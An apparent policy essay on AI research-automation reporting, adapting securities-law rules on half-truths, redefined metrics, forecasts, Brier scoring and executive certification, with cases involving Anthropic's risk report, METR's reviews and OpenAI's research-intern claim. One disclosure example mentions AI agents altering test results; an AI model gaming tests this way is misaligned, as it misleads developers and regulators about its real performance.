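Suppose a developer's staff used to review 80% of its AI-written code and now review 30%. The developer tells a half-truth if it announces that AI writes 90% of its code and that engineers review the results carefully, without mentioning the drop, but not if it publishes nothing about its use of AI. Its lawyers would probably advise it to delete the remark about review, or the whole announcement. A law that prohibited only half-truths would therefore give developers a reason to publish less. If the law requires developers to report the review rate,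 leaving it out is a breach, and nobody has to prove that the omission made another statement misleading.

Vague statements cause a similar difficulty. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR, wants companies to produce much more concrete evidence before outsiders concentrate on checking claims. A required list would produce some of that evidence. It would also make the half-truth rule easier to enforce, because a number is easier to prove misleading than a word like "significantly".

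### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, described the company's research as significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Readers had reason to care whether the pace had doubled, because that is one condition of the acceleration threshold in Anthropic's safety framework. On 14 August, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), a news report for investors, reported that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast.

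METR, which had read a private version of the report, published its review on 5 November, almost 12 weeks later. It agreed with Anthropic that the models in use on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold.

The private version was less definite than the public one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on METR's findings, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

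The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", would be accurate for an estimate of either 1.2 or 1.97, but the two imply very different chances that the true factor exceeds 2. If the estimate is as uncertain as the example developer's, with a standard error of 0.147 on the logarithmic scale, that chance is about 1 in 4,000 for an estimate of 1.2 and 46% for an estimate of 1.97. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would reduce the 46%. If the company had lowered its best guess from 1.97 to 1.85 for that reason, the chance would still be about 30%.

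Whether the public sentence was a half-truth depends on what a reasonable reader would have taken from it. An unqualified "not yet" suggests some confidence that the true figure was below 2, but Anthropic's private text did not express that confidence. The omitted doubt also concerned the value that mattered most under the company's own framework. By the reasoning in the SEC staff's materiality bulletin, a small difference can be important when it determines whether a company has crossed a threshold.

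Anthropic has a serious defense. Its best estimate was below 2, and it thought the error was more likely to be in the reassuring direction. According to Benzinga, the company acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks of autonomous AI, so the public report was not uniformly confident. The report's introduction has a section on redactions, so careful readers could tell that they did not have the full text. A factor above 2 would not have been enough to meet the threshold, because the framework sets other conditions too. Anthropic also gave METR the private version and apparently let METR publish the contrast between the two versions, although Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review.

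A lawsuit under Rule 10b-5 would face further obstacles. The plaintiff would have to prove scienter and connect the statement to a purchase or sale of shares, and Anthropic was still a private company in August. Courts are also more lenient about opinions, and this kind of estimate is partly an opinion. One could reasonably argue that the sentence was misleading, but proving a violation would take much more.

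A drafter can avoid most of this argument by requiring the estimate itself. Anthropic could have written: "Our central estimate is just below 2. We think it is more likely too high than too low, but the true figure could plausibly exceed 2." Those two sentences would probably not help a competitor, since they reveal nothing about how Anthropic does its research. They are also better than METR's "roughly two", which leaves out Anthropic's reason for thinking the estimate too high.

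The public learned about the private wording only because Anthropic agreed to a review that its framework apparently did not require. The company had not found that it had crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested a review of the August report.

In May, METR accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's February report but not the evidence for it. Anthropic planned to revise the report in response. METR published separate reviews of the original and of the expected changes, and recommended that readers use the review of the original. A reporting law should require that the first version of each report stay available after a correction, so that readers can see what the developer changed.

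### How the SEC regulates company-defined figures

The SEC's first case about adjusted earnings concerned a half-truth. In October 1999, Trump Hotels & Casino Resorts announced a quarterly profit of 63 cents a share, above the 54 cents that analysts had forecast. The company disclosed that this figure excluded a one-off charge of $81.4 million, but not that it included a one-off gain of $17.2 million, without which the company would have missed the forecast. The SEC issued an order against the company in January 2002.

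Later that year, in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, Congress instructed the SEC to write rules for such figures. The SEC wrote Regulation G, which took effect in March 2003. A listed company that publishes a financial measure that departs from US generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP) must also give the most comparable GAAP figure and a reconciliation, which shows each step from one figure to the other. If an executive uses such a measure in a speech or interview, the company can post the reconciliation online and tell the audience where to find it.

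Item 10(e) of Regulation S-K, another set of SEC rules, adds stricter conditions for formal filings, some of which also apply to earnings announcements. The company must give the GAAP figure equal or greater prominence and explain why it thinks its own measure is useful to investors. In filings, it also may not exclude a cost as "non-recurring" if a similar one occurred in the past two years or is reasonably likely to occur in the next two. In 2018 the security company ADT paid a $100,000 penalty over earnings releases that highlighted adjusted figures without giving the GAAP figures equal prominence.

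Groupon's 2011 share offering shows why it is useful to compare a company's own measure of profit with the standard one. The discount-voucher company's offering document featured a measure that left out what it spent on online marketing to attract new subscribers. By this measure, Groupon made about $61 million in 2010, but under the accounting standards it had an operating loss of about $420 million. SEC staff questioned the measure, and Groupon removed it from the document before selling any shares. Investors who saw both numbers could work out that the business depended on the marketing spending Groupon had excluded.

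Regulation G and Item 10(e) do not cover active users, subscriber counts or other operating figures, because no GAAP figure exists for comparison. The SEC addressed these key performance indicators in January 2020 guidance. A company that publishes one should define it clearly and explain how it is calculated, why it is useful to investors and how managers use it. The company should also consider disclosing important assumptions behind it. If the method changes, the company should consider disclosing what changed, why, and how the change affected current and previously published figures. For a significant change, it may need to recast earlier figures using the new method.

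The guidance lets each company decide whether a change is material enough to mention. It also doesn't require companies to publish any particular indicator or to keep publishing one. An AI law could fairly easily turn the guidance's recommendations into requirements, since they would apply to a few figures at a few developers.

Reconciliation needs more adaptation. It works in accounting because both figures are in dollars and one follows a standard definition. A developer could reconcile its own version of the AI-led share with the legal definition by listing the tasks that only one of them counts. It could not reconcile OpenAI's agent-workdays with an AI-led share, because hours of agent activity do not measure how much work was completed. In that case, the developer should put the required metric beside its own and explain in a sentence or two why they may move differently.

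### What happened to adjusted earnings after Regulation G

Fewer companies reported adjusted earnings after the SEC intervened. *Financial Reporting Regulation and the Reporting of Pro Forma Earnings* (Entwistle, Feltham and Mbagwu, 2006) found that the share of S&P 500 companies reporting them fell from 77% in 2001 to 54% in 2003. Regulation G was probably not the only cause, because the Enron scandal broke in late 2001 and gave managers other reasons to be careful about their accounts over the next two years.

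The adjusted earnings figures that companies still published after the SEC intervened were more useful on the whole. In *SEC Scrutiny and the Evolution of Non-GAAP Reporting* (2008), Kalin Kolev, Carol Marquardt and Sarah McVay examined the costs that companies excluded from these figures. An exceptional cost should do little to predict later profits, and the excluded costs came closer to meeting this test after the intervention. The companies that stopped publishing adjusted earnings had previously made some of the least justified exclusions.

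The same study also found signs of evasion. Costs that companies labelled "special items" became less exceptional, which suggests that some managers had moved ordinary expenses into that category. Similarly, if the law barred an AI developer from counting a task as AI-led once a person had corrected the AI, the developer could label the correction as part of the final check.

The prominence of a figure seems to affect readers even when all the figures are available. In *Are Investors Influenced by Pro Forma Emphasis and Reconciliations in Earnings Announcements?* (2006), W. Brooke Elliott gave participants earnings announcements that contained the same information arranged differently. Nonprofessional investors judged the company more favourably when the announcement emphasised adjusted earnings, but a side-by-side reconciliation reduced the effect. The second result is encouraging for AI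 reports, whose readers will include many officials and journalists with no background in AI research.

If Regulation G reduced the use of adjusted figures, the effect did not last. The research firm Audit Analytics found that 97% of S&P 500 companies used at least one in 2017, compared with 59% in 1996. A drafter need not see this as a failure, because a company's own figures may be useful to readers, provided that the standard figure is next to them.

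### Redefined and dropped metrics

Twitter replaced a falling metric with a rising one in February 2019. It had 321 million monthly users at the end of 2018, 9 million fewer than a year earlier. The company said it would stop publishing this figure after one more quarter and instead report "monetizable" daily users, meaning people to whom it could show advertisements on a given day. It had 126 million of these, 9% more than a year earlier.

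Twitter handled the change well in several respects. It defined the new metric, gave figures for earlier quarters and warned that other companies counted daily users more broadly. Daily use was arguably also a better guide to advertising revenue. But once Twitter stopped reporting monthly users, readers could no longer follow the series that had been declining, and no rule required Twitter to continue it.

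In April 2022, Twitter disclosed that it had overstated the new metric since early 2019 by counting some people with several linked accounts as several users. The error was about 1.9 million users in the last quarter of 2021, or roughly 1% of the total. Twitter recast the figures only as far back as the end of 2020, because it had not kept the older data. An AI law that requires developers to recast earlier quarters should therefore require them to keep the underlying records. Agent logs are large, so the regulator could limit the retention period to perhaps three years and allow developers to keep a properly chosen sample.

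In November 2018 Apple announced that it would stop publishing how many iPhones, iPads and Macs it sold each quarter. Its finance chief, Luca Maestri, argued that the number sold in 90 days did not necessarily reflect the strength of the business. The argument had some merit, because Apple was selling phones at a widening range of prices. Two months later, Apple cut its revenue forecast for the quarter that had just ended, mainly because of weak iPhone sales in China. iPhone revenue for that quarter fell 15% from a year earlier, and investors could not see how much of the fall came from lower unit sales.

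The timing does not prove that Apple knew in November how bad the quarter would be. A rule requiring Apple to report unit sales for two more quarters would have made its motive less important, because investors would have had the figures either way. Requiring companies to report an old AI metric alongside its replacement for a time would have the same benefit.

### Rules for a reporting duty

A drafter could adapt these securities rules as follows. The regulator would be whichever body owns the definitions of the metrics.

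- The developer reports every required metric in the regulator's table, in the order the regulator sets, with figures for the current quarter and the previous seven.
- Whenever the developer publishes a research automation metric of its own, it gives the closest required metric with equal prominence and explains the difference.
- If it changes a definition or method, it describes the change, gives the reason and the effect, and recasts the earlier quarters.
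- It gives a margin of error for each estimate and discloses any reason to think the estimate is too high or too low.
- It does not express more certainty in a public report than in the confidential version.
- It fills every empty cell in the table with a reason from a fixed list.

The fixed order addresses companies' tendency to emphasise whichever earnings figure makes their performance look better, which Robert Bowen, Angela Davis and Dawn Matsumoto documented in *Emphasis on Pro Forma versus GAAP Earnings in Quarterly Press Releases* (2005). An AI developer has at least as much choice of figures. Mowshowitz describes an internal Anthropic system, known only as Model 2, that was 1.5 points ahead of the earlier Mythos 5 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored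 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic published both results, but a developer free to choose could use the index to suggest that little had changed, or the test to suggest a large improvement.

The table must also specify which models it covers. In a later post, Mowshowitz explains that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made that argument much harder to defend. Developers should therefore include models they use internally but have not released, even if the public table identifies them only by number.

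A margin of error can be selective if it omits some sources of error. In METR's separate October assessment, as Brinsa recounts, the main interval for Anthropic's acceleration was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. The central estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on assumptions about how difficult the test questions were. A developer should have to state which sources of error its interval covers and show how the result changes under a few alternative methods that the regulator chooses.

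Public reports will sometimes have to omit figures that the confidential version contains, and the rule on certainty would still allow this. If the regulator agreed that an exact acceleration factor was commercially sensitive, the developer could replace it with a range, but could not change "plausibly above 2" to "below 2". The developer also should not be able to give the franker version only to investors or other favoured audiences.

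Developers should have to choose from a fixed list of reasons for omitting a metric, because open-ended explanations tend to become formulaic. Companies listed in the UK must either comply with the provisions of a corporate governance code or explain why they have not. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud studied 245 of them in *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2010) and found that those departing from the code often gave standard, uninformative explanations. An AI law could accept only three reasons: the developer did not measure the quantity, it tried but could not produce a reliable figure, or it gave the figure to the regulator confidentially. A developer that had measured a bad result would then have to lie to appear not to have measured it.

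A fixed table may omit something important or make an unusual quarter hard to interpret, so developers should be free to add commentary and extra figures below it. The law should also prohibit half-truths generally, including in that commentary, press releases and executives' interviews. Unlike Rule 10b-5, the prohibition should not require a connection to the sale of securities, since officials and members of the public can be misled without buying shares.

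### The example developer's announcement

The example developer, which now counts tasks with one correction as AI-led, could announce this quarter's result as follows:

> AI led 30% of our research this quarter, up from 20% last quarter.

The company calculated both numbers correctly but used a different definition for each. It recasts the earlier figure by going back through last quarter's records and adding the tasks that had one correction, which gives 27%.

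| Definition of AI-led work | Last quarter | This quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: no correction before the final check | 20% | 23% | +3 points |
| New: up to one correction | 27% | 30% | +3 points |

The share rose by three points under either definition, not ten. A reader of the announcement who expected another ten points every quarter would predict that AI would lead 70% of the work in a year. At three points a quarter, it would lead 42%. There is good reason to publish both rows, because they will not always show the same change if corrected tasks become more or less common between quarters.

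A compliant announcement is longer but still fits in a press release:

> AI led 30% of our research this quarter, up from 27% last quarter, measured by the hours a person would have needed to do the work. We now count tasks as AI-led if a person corrected the AI once. Under our earlier definition, the share rose from 20% to 23%.

The developer should also add its reason for the change, such as that engineers were recording trivial corrections inconsistently.

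The same rules would catch a developer that wanted its automation to look smaller. If it had started with the lenient definition and switched to the strict one, it would have published 27% last quarter and 23% this quarter. Officials would have seen a drop of four percentage points even though AI had taken on more of the work.

The company should also report its estimated acceleration factor of 1.8 with its interval and the 24% chance that the true factor is above 2. The statement "Our research is not yet twice as fast" would be consistent with the estimate, but it would hide how close the company might be to that threshold.

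## Handling forecasts and opinions

The example developer's announcement describes work that AI has already done. Officials also need to know what is coming, because hiring inspectors or writing a new rule takes months. The developer is well placed to tell them, since it knows which models it is training and how much computing power it has ordered. But forecasts are the easiest statements to slant, because nobody can show on the day of publication that a forecast of 60% for next year is wrong, whereas an inspector can check a reported AI-led share of 30% against the company's records.

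US securities law treats forecasts more leniently than reports of past results because honest forecasters are often wrong, and a company that had to pay for every failed forecast would stop making them.

### The 1995 safe harbour

Until the 1970s, the SEC generally kept forecasts out of company filings because it considered them unreliable. It later encouraged them, but companies complained that shareholders sued whenever results fell short and the share price dropped. Congress responded with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which created a statutory safe harbour for forecasts.

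The safe harbour covers companies that already file reports with the SEC, and people who speak for them. It applies only to forward-looking statements, which include projections of revenue and other financial items, management's plans and objectives for future operations, and the assumptions behind any of these. A target date for an automated researcher would probably count as an objective. A forecast of the acceleration factor is harder to classify because it is neither a financial item nor clearly a plan. An AI law should therefore list the forecasts it covers.

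If the example developer were listed and predicted that AI would lead 60% of its research in a year, it could protect itself by labelling the prediction as forward-looking and adding meaningful cautionary language. This language would have to name the important factors that could prove the prediction wrong, such as a delay to a data centre the company is relying on. In a written statement, a bare warning that "actual results may differ" would not be enough.

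Even without a proper warning, the developer would be liable only if the plaintiff proved that an executive officer made or approved the forecast with actual knowledge that it was false or misleading. Recklessness, which can be enough for a false statement of fact, is not enough for a forecast. Because the statute joins these two protections with "or", several appeals courts have held that a company with adequate warnings is protected whatever its officers knew. Under that reading, a company could publish a forecast it did not believe and avoid paying shareholders.

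Judges have struggled to decide whether a warning is meaningful without seeing what the company knew. In *Asher v. Baxter* (2004), an appeals court let shareholders of a medical products company seek its internal documents, because the company might have left out the risks it considered most serious. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, some commentators feared that companies would stop forecasting after this decision, but that did not happen.

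It can also be hard to tell a forecast from a statement about the present. In 2017 Tesla said it was on track to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year. It reached that rate about six months late. In *Wochos v. Tesla* (2021), an appeals court treated "on track" as part of the forecast, so the safe harbour applied. A developer that said it was "on track" to build an automated researcher could make the same argument, even though readers would take the phrase as a report on current progress.

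Congress withheld the safe harbour where it thought investors needed more protection. The safe harbour does not cover forecasts in initial public offerings, tender offers or audited-style financial statements, or forecasts by penny-stock issuers or by companies that a court or regulator has found in breach of the antifraud laws in the past three years. Anthropic therefore had no statutory safe harbour when it wrote in its offering document that it "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold. Courts can still apply the older "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which a specific warning may stop a forecast from being misleading. OpenAI is outside the 1995 safe harbour because it is still private.

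The safe harbour applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still bring a case. It also creates no duty to update a forecast. A developer could predict in January that AI would lead 40% of its research by December, learn in March that the figure would be nearer 70%, and leave the January forecast on its website.

### Opinions that hide their basis

An acceleration factor of 1.8 describes the present, but it is partly an opinion because it depends on judgements about which index to use and how fast progress would have been without AI. The leading case on statements of opinion is the Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015).

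Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing home residents, stated in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful. The federal government later sued it, alleging that it took kickbacks from manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares argued that the statement was untrue. The Supreme Court disagreed, since a company that sincerely holds an opinion does not misstate a fact just because the opinion turns out wrong.

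The Court then explained how a sincere opinion could still mislead. A reasonable investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" expects the company to have looked into the law. The statement could therefore mislead if the company doesn't disclose that it never asked a lawyer, or that its lawyers advised the opposite. But the company need not mention every doubt. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer objected, it could leave out the objection. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to apply this test.

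Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but thought the test too generous to plaintiffs. He argued that someone who relies on an expert's opinion also relies on the expert to decide how much investigation is enough. He said the majority's approach would let investors attack any opinion that proved wrong by claiming the inquiry behind it was inadequate. The majority replied that a company can avoid liability by disclosing the basis of its opinion or making clear how tentative it is.

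Suppose the example developer writes, "We believe our research will not reach twice its earlier pace within six months." If the team that measures acceleration has told executives that doubling is more likely than not, the sentence is misleading, even if the chief executive sincerely disagrees with the team. The developer could fix the sentence by adding the team's view. It would not have to report that one engineer in another department expected doubling sooner.

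*Omnicare* interpreted a provision on registration statements. Under the ruling, investors must identify the particular facts a company left out, which is difficult from outside the company. A reporting law could spare officials that search by requiring the developer to state who made an estimate, what data they used, and whether the responsible team disagreed with the published view.

### Warnings about events that have already happened

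The safe harbour rewards companies for listing what could go wrong. But readers may take a warning that something *could* happen to mean that it has not happened yet. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has held that such a warning can mislead if the event has already happened.

In 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed private information from hundreds of thousands of users over three years. An internal memo warned of serious consequences if the public found out. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then filed two quarterly reports stating that its risk factors had not materially changed. Those risk factors included a warning that privacy concerns could damage its reputation. The Ninth Circuit let the shareholders' claim go ahead (*In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation*, 2021). Alphabet argued that it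 had fixed the flaw before filing, but the court replied that disclosing it could still damage users' trust. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

The same court applied this reasoning to Facebook, which had warned in its annual report for 2016 that third parties could misuse its users' data. Facebook already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. The Ninth Circuit majority held in *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023) that shareholders had adequately alleged that the warning was misleading, though one judge dissented on that point. Facebook appealed, and the Justice Department supported the shareholders. The Supreme Court heard argument in *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* (2024) but dismissed the appeal without deciding the question. Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, has treated risk warnings in an unpublished decision as statements about the future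 that would not generally mislead anyone about the present.

Critics think the Ninth Circuit's approach will make filings worse. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* (2024) argues that companies will overwhelm investors with past incidents that do not matter. Companies can also respond with a standard disclaimer that covers every risk, which would not help readers tell which risks have materialised. Soon after the Alphabet decision, Morrison Foerster's *De-Risking Your Risk Disclosures* advised clients to consider stating that a listed risk might already have materialised.

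A drafter can avoid both problems by requiring developers to report past events separately from warnings about what might happen. For each risk on a short list, the developer would state how many times, if any, the event had occurred during the quarter. The warning "Agents may alter test results" would then appear beside "three confirmed cases this quarter" or "none found".

### Did the safe harbour improve forecasts?

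Critics of the 1995 Act feared that it would let executives publish inflated forecasts to raise the share price. An early SEC staff report found that companies were reluctant to forecast much more than before. But *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) found that, in a sample of 523 computer and pharmaceutical companies, more companies issued earnings and sales forecasts after the Act, and the average number of forecasts per company rose. The increase was larger at companies at greater risk of being sued, which suggests that the legal change was at least partly responsible.

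Forecast errors did not change significantly in size or direction. Stanford Business School (1998), announcing an earlier version of the study, reported that some companies also gave more detail, such as narrower ranges. But the new forecasts were mainly good news about the distant future and bad news about the near future. A developer with similar habits might predict great benefits from automated research in three years while disclosing a failure of oversight only shortly before it became public.

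These results support giving companies some protection, but investors could compare a sales forecast with published accounts within months, which helped keep companies honest. An AI developer may forecast an event that is several years away and that nobody has defined, so readers could not check the forecast in the same way.

The cautionary language has a poorer record. Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard's *Carrot or Stick?* (2016) found that while risk factors were voluntary, companies at high risk of lawsuits disclosed more of them than other companies did, revised the wording more from year to year, and wrote more readably. These differences shrank after the SEC made risk factors mandatory in 2005. Richard Cazier, Jeff McMullin and John Treu's *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2021) found that judges and SEC staff were less likely to fault long, generic warnings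 than short, specific ones. Lawyers therefore have good reason to advise clients to copy last year's list, even though this is bad for readers.

SEC chair Paul Atkins complained in February 2026 that risk factors are "written by lawyers for lawyers". According to Mondaq's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform*, he proposed a shared repository of general risks. An AI regulator could similarly publish the risks that all frontier developers face and give a developer no credit for repeating them.

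### Projections by blank-cheque companies

A special purpose acquisition company (SPAC) is a shell company that raises money from the public and then merges with a private business, which becomes listed without its own offering. The 1995 Act excludes blank-cheque companies from the safe harbour, but the SEC's definition of a blank-cheque company covered only issuers of penny stock, which most SPACs were not. Many companies concluded that the safe harbour would protect forecasts published in a SPAC merger, including ones they would not have risked in an ordinary offering.

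SPACs accounted for 54.9% of US initial public offerings in 2020, according to Blankespoor and colleagues. Their study of mergers from 2004 to 2021, *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* (2022), found that 80% of the companies gave projections, which extended four years ahead on average. Only 35% of the companies whose later revenue could be compared with their projections met or exceeded them, and the longer forecasts did worse.

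The people making these forecasts had strong incentives to be optimistic. *Should SPAC Forecasts be Sacked?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021) explains that a SPAC's sponsors need shareholders to approve the merger, while the private company wants a higher price. Frontier developers raising money have a similar incentive. But the 35% figure does not measure the effect of the safe harbour, because the companies that chose SPACs were often young and hard to value, and might have missed their forecasts under any rule.

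In January 2024 the SEC (2024) made the safe harbour unavailable to SPACs and required companies to disclose the material bases and assumptions behind projections in SPAC mergers. The rules took effect that July. Yuchi Yao of the University of Oregon estimates in *The Pros and Cons of IPOs and SPAC Mergers* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that the change in liability does more harm than good. In Yao's simulation, it saves less sophisticated investors about $5.75 billion by preventing weak mergers but reduces the value of private companies by about $9.80 billion because it closes off a way to raise money.

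That estimate depends on a model of how companies choose to go public, so it does not transfer to forecasts filed with a safety regulator. The regulator could still adopt Yao's proposed remedy, which leaves companies free to forecast but requires them to disclose key assumptions and downside scenarios, and to present uncertainty in a standard way.

### OpenAI's dated targets

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company expected to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). He specified March 2028 for the second target and conceded that OpenAI might fail completely.

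On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first target "according to our measurements". OpenAI defines a research intern as working under human direction on clearly specified tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI had fixed the date and the job title in advance, but apparently not a public test of whether a system qualified. Accounts from March 2026 describe a more independent system than the September definition does. AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* predicted a system that could run experiments autonomously and make small discoveries. S5 Labs' *OpenAI's Path to Autonomous AI Researchers* (2026) described one that could tackle specific problems from start to finish. On Epoch AI's scale, that sounds like level 5, whereas "under human direction" could describe level 4 or even level 3. These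 secondhand accounts may have overstated the goal, so they do not prove that OpenAI lowered its standard, though OpenAI cannot easily disprove it without a test on record.

An outsider also could not have checked the claim from the evidence OpenAI published, much of which concerned activity. The number of experiments per researcher was higher than at any time since January 2025, although OpenAI's computing power had also grown. One team had stopped holding troubleshooting sessions because fewer colleagues came. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays does not show how many researchers the agents could replace.

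The success rates were more relevant. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed real research tasks, left out cases with uncertain outcomes, and found that success rates had generally risen since January. But it did not specify what success rate would qualify an agent as an intern, or limit how often a person could step in. Its figure on human intervention covered tasks of four to eight hours, not tasks of a few days.

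OpenAI's claim may well be true, since METR had already found that a rival's model could manage software tasks of at least 16 hours. But OpenAI set the target, chose the definition and judged the result, so Fortune (2026) was right to attribute the achievement to the company's "own metrics". The safe harbour would not have protected the September announcement even if OpenAI had been a listed company, because a claim to have reached a target is a statement of present fact.

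OpenAI still has time to do better with the second target. It now describes an automated researcher that works "under human supervision", which leaves open how much supervision is allowed. It could publish a test today that requires the system, for example, to complete at least half of 50 research projects with no human help between the initial request and the final review. Outside assessors would choose the projects, each worth about a month of a skilled researcher's time. People would argue about those numbers, but in March 2028 they could agree on whether OpenAI had met them.

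### How much protection to give

Full protection would encourage developers to publish forecasts, as the 1995 Act seems to have done for listed companies. It would suit a law meant mainly to get more information quickly. But it would also protect forecasts that executives did not believe, and the SPAC record shows how optimistic long-range projections can be when the speaker needs to close a deal.

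Without protection, developers would think harder before making claims, but they would also avoid making them, much as companies in traditional offerings tend to leave out forecasts. If the law required forecasts anyway, developers' lawyers would have good reason to word them too vaguely to be proved wrong.

A better design would protect a developer from liability for being wrong, provided that each forecast included:

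- an event and a deadline, defined precisely enough for an outsider to decide whether the event had happened
- a probability, rounded to the nearest 10%
- the main evidence and assumptions, and any materially different forecast by the team responsible
- the name of the person or body that would judge the outcome.

The developer would lose the protection if it published a probability it did not believe, even if it included a good warning. Under the 1995 Act, by contrast, a good warning can excuse a dishonest forecast.

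A probability is clearer than "likely", which conceals the same judgement and lets each reader interpret it differently. Some may object that a probability gives a false impression of precision, because nobody can calculate the chance of an automated researcher by 2028 like the odds in a card game. But AI executives already use numbers when they want to. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at above 60%. An official could score that prediction if Clark gave an exact figure and defined "fully".

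A stronger objection is that the conditions would discourage voluntary forecasts, since publishing nothing would be easier. The law should therefore require every developer to give probabilities for the same few questions each quarter, such as whether its acceleration factor will exceed 2 within a year. The quarterly answers would also replace outdated forecasts.

### Scoring the example developer's forecasts

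The example developer reports an AI-led share of 30% under its current definition. It forecasts a 70% chance that the share will reach at least 40% within a year and a 20% chance that it will reach at least 50%.

Officials can grade these forecasts with the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no event, the score is

(*p* − *o*)²,

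where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 1.

| AI-led share after a year | Score for "at least 40%" | Score for "at least 50%" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 | 0.265 |
| From 40% to just under 50% | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 | 0.065 |
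| 50% or more | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 | 0.365 |

Someone who answered 50% to both questions would score 0.25 whatever happened. The developer does much better than that if the share ends up in the forties, and worse if it ends up lower or higher.

The score also rewards honesty. If the developer believes it has a 70% chance of reaching 40%, it should expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 for saying so. If it says 90% to impress investors, its expected score worsens to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Saying 50% to reassure a regulator also gives 0.25. This incentive works only if the developer cares about its score, which is more likely if readers can see it.

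A single result is weak evidence about a forecaster, because an event with a 30% chance happens fairly often, but several past scores together are useful. Suppose the developer gave a 70% chance to each of ten earlier increases in automation, and only four happened. Its average score is (4 × 0.09 + 6 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.33, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. A reader who saw that record beside the new forecast would have good reason to think 70% is too high.

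The Brier score does not show the direction of the errors, so the developer should also report that it gave these events a 70% chance and 40% of them happened. Even ten forecasts are not conclusive. If 70% had been the right probability each time and the events were independent, four or fewer would still have happened about 5% of the time. Forecasts about one company are rarely independent, since a single delayed model could make several wrong at once. Requiring some three-month forecasts alongside the one-year ones would build a record sooner.

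Comparisons between developers are fair only if the developers answer the same questions, because otherwise one could earn an excellent score by predicting near-certain outcomes. The regulator should also judge each outcome by the definition that applied when the developer made the forecast. Otherwise, a developer whose AI-led share ended the year at 38% could reach 40% by changing the definition to allow a second correction.

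## Verifying the figures

Officials can score the example developer's forecasts only if they can trust the AI-led share they compare them with. The developer calculates that share itself, from records that nobody outside the company has seen. Securities law addresses the same problem in company accounts with three layers of checks. Executives certify the figures and the system that produces them, an outside auditor tests both, and a public body inspects the auditor.

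### What executives sign

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Both companies' chief executives denied knowing about the frauds, a defence that Section 302 of the Act makes harder. The chief executive and the chief financial officer must each certify in every quarterly and annual report that they have reviewed it, that as far as they know it contains no material falsehood or half-truth, and that the financial statements fairly present the company's position. They also accept responsibility for the company's controls, the procedures for keeping the figures right and bringing important facts to their attention. If they know of serious flaws in the controls over the accounts, or of fraud by anyone who operates those controls, they must tell the auditor and the board's audit committee.

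Section 404 requires management to assess each year whether the controls over the accounts work, and at larger companies the outside auditor gives a separate opinion. The company must disclose any material weakness, meaning a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility of the controls missing a material error. A newly listed company has until its second annual report to comply.

If a listed developer put its AI-led share in a quarterly report, the executives' signatures would cover it, but the section 404 audit would not, because the share is not part of the financial statements. An AI reporting law would therefore need its own certification and audit requirements. The chief executive should sign with the head of research rather than the finance chief, who rarely knows how engineers classify a task. They can certify that the company's measurement team produced an acceleration factor of 1.8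 by the prescribed method, from complete data, and that they know of no better estimate, but they cannot honestly certify that the factor is 1.8.

### What certification and control audits achieved

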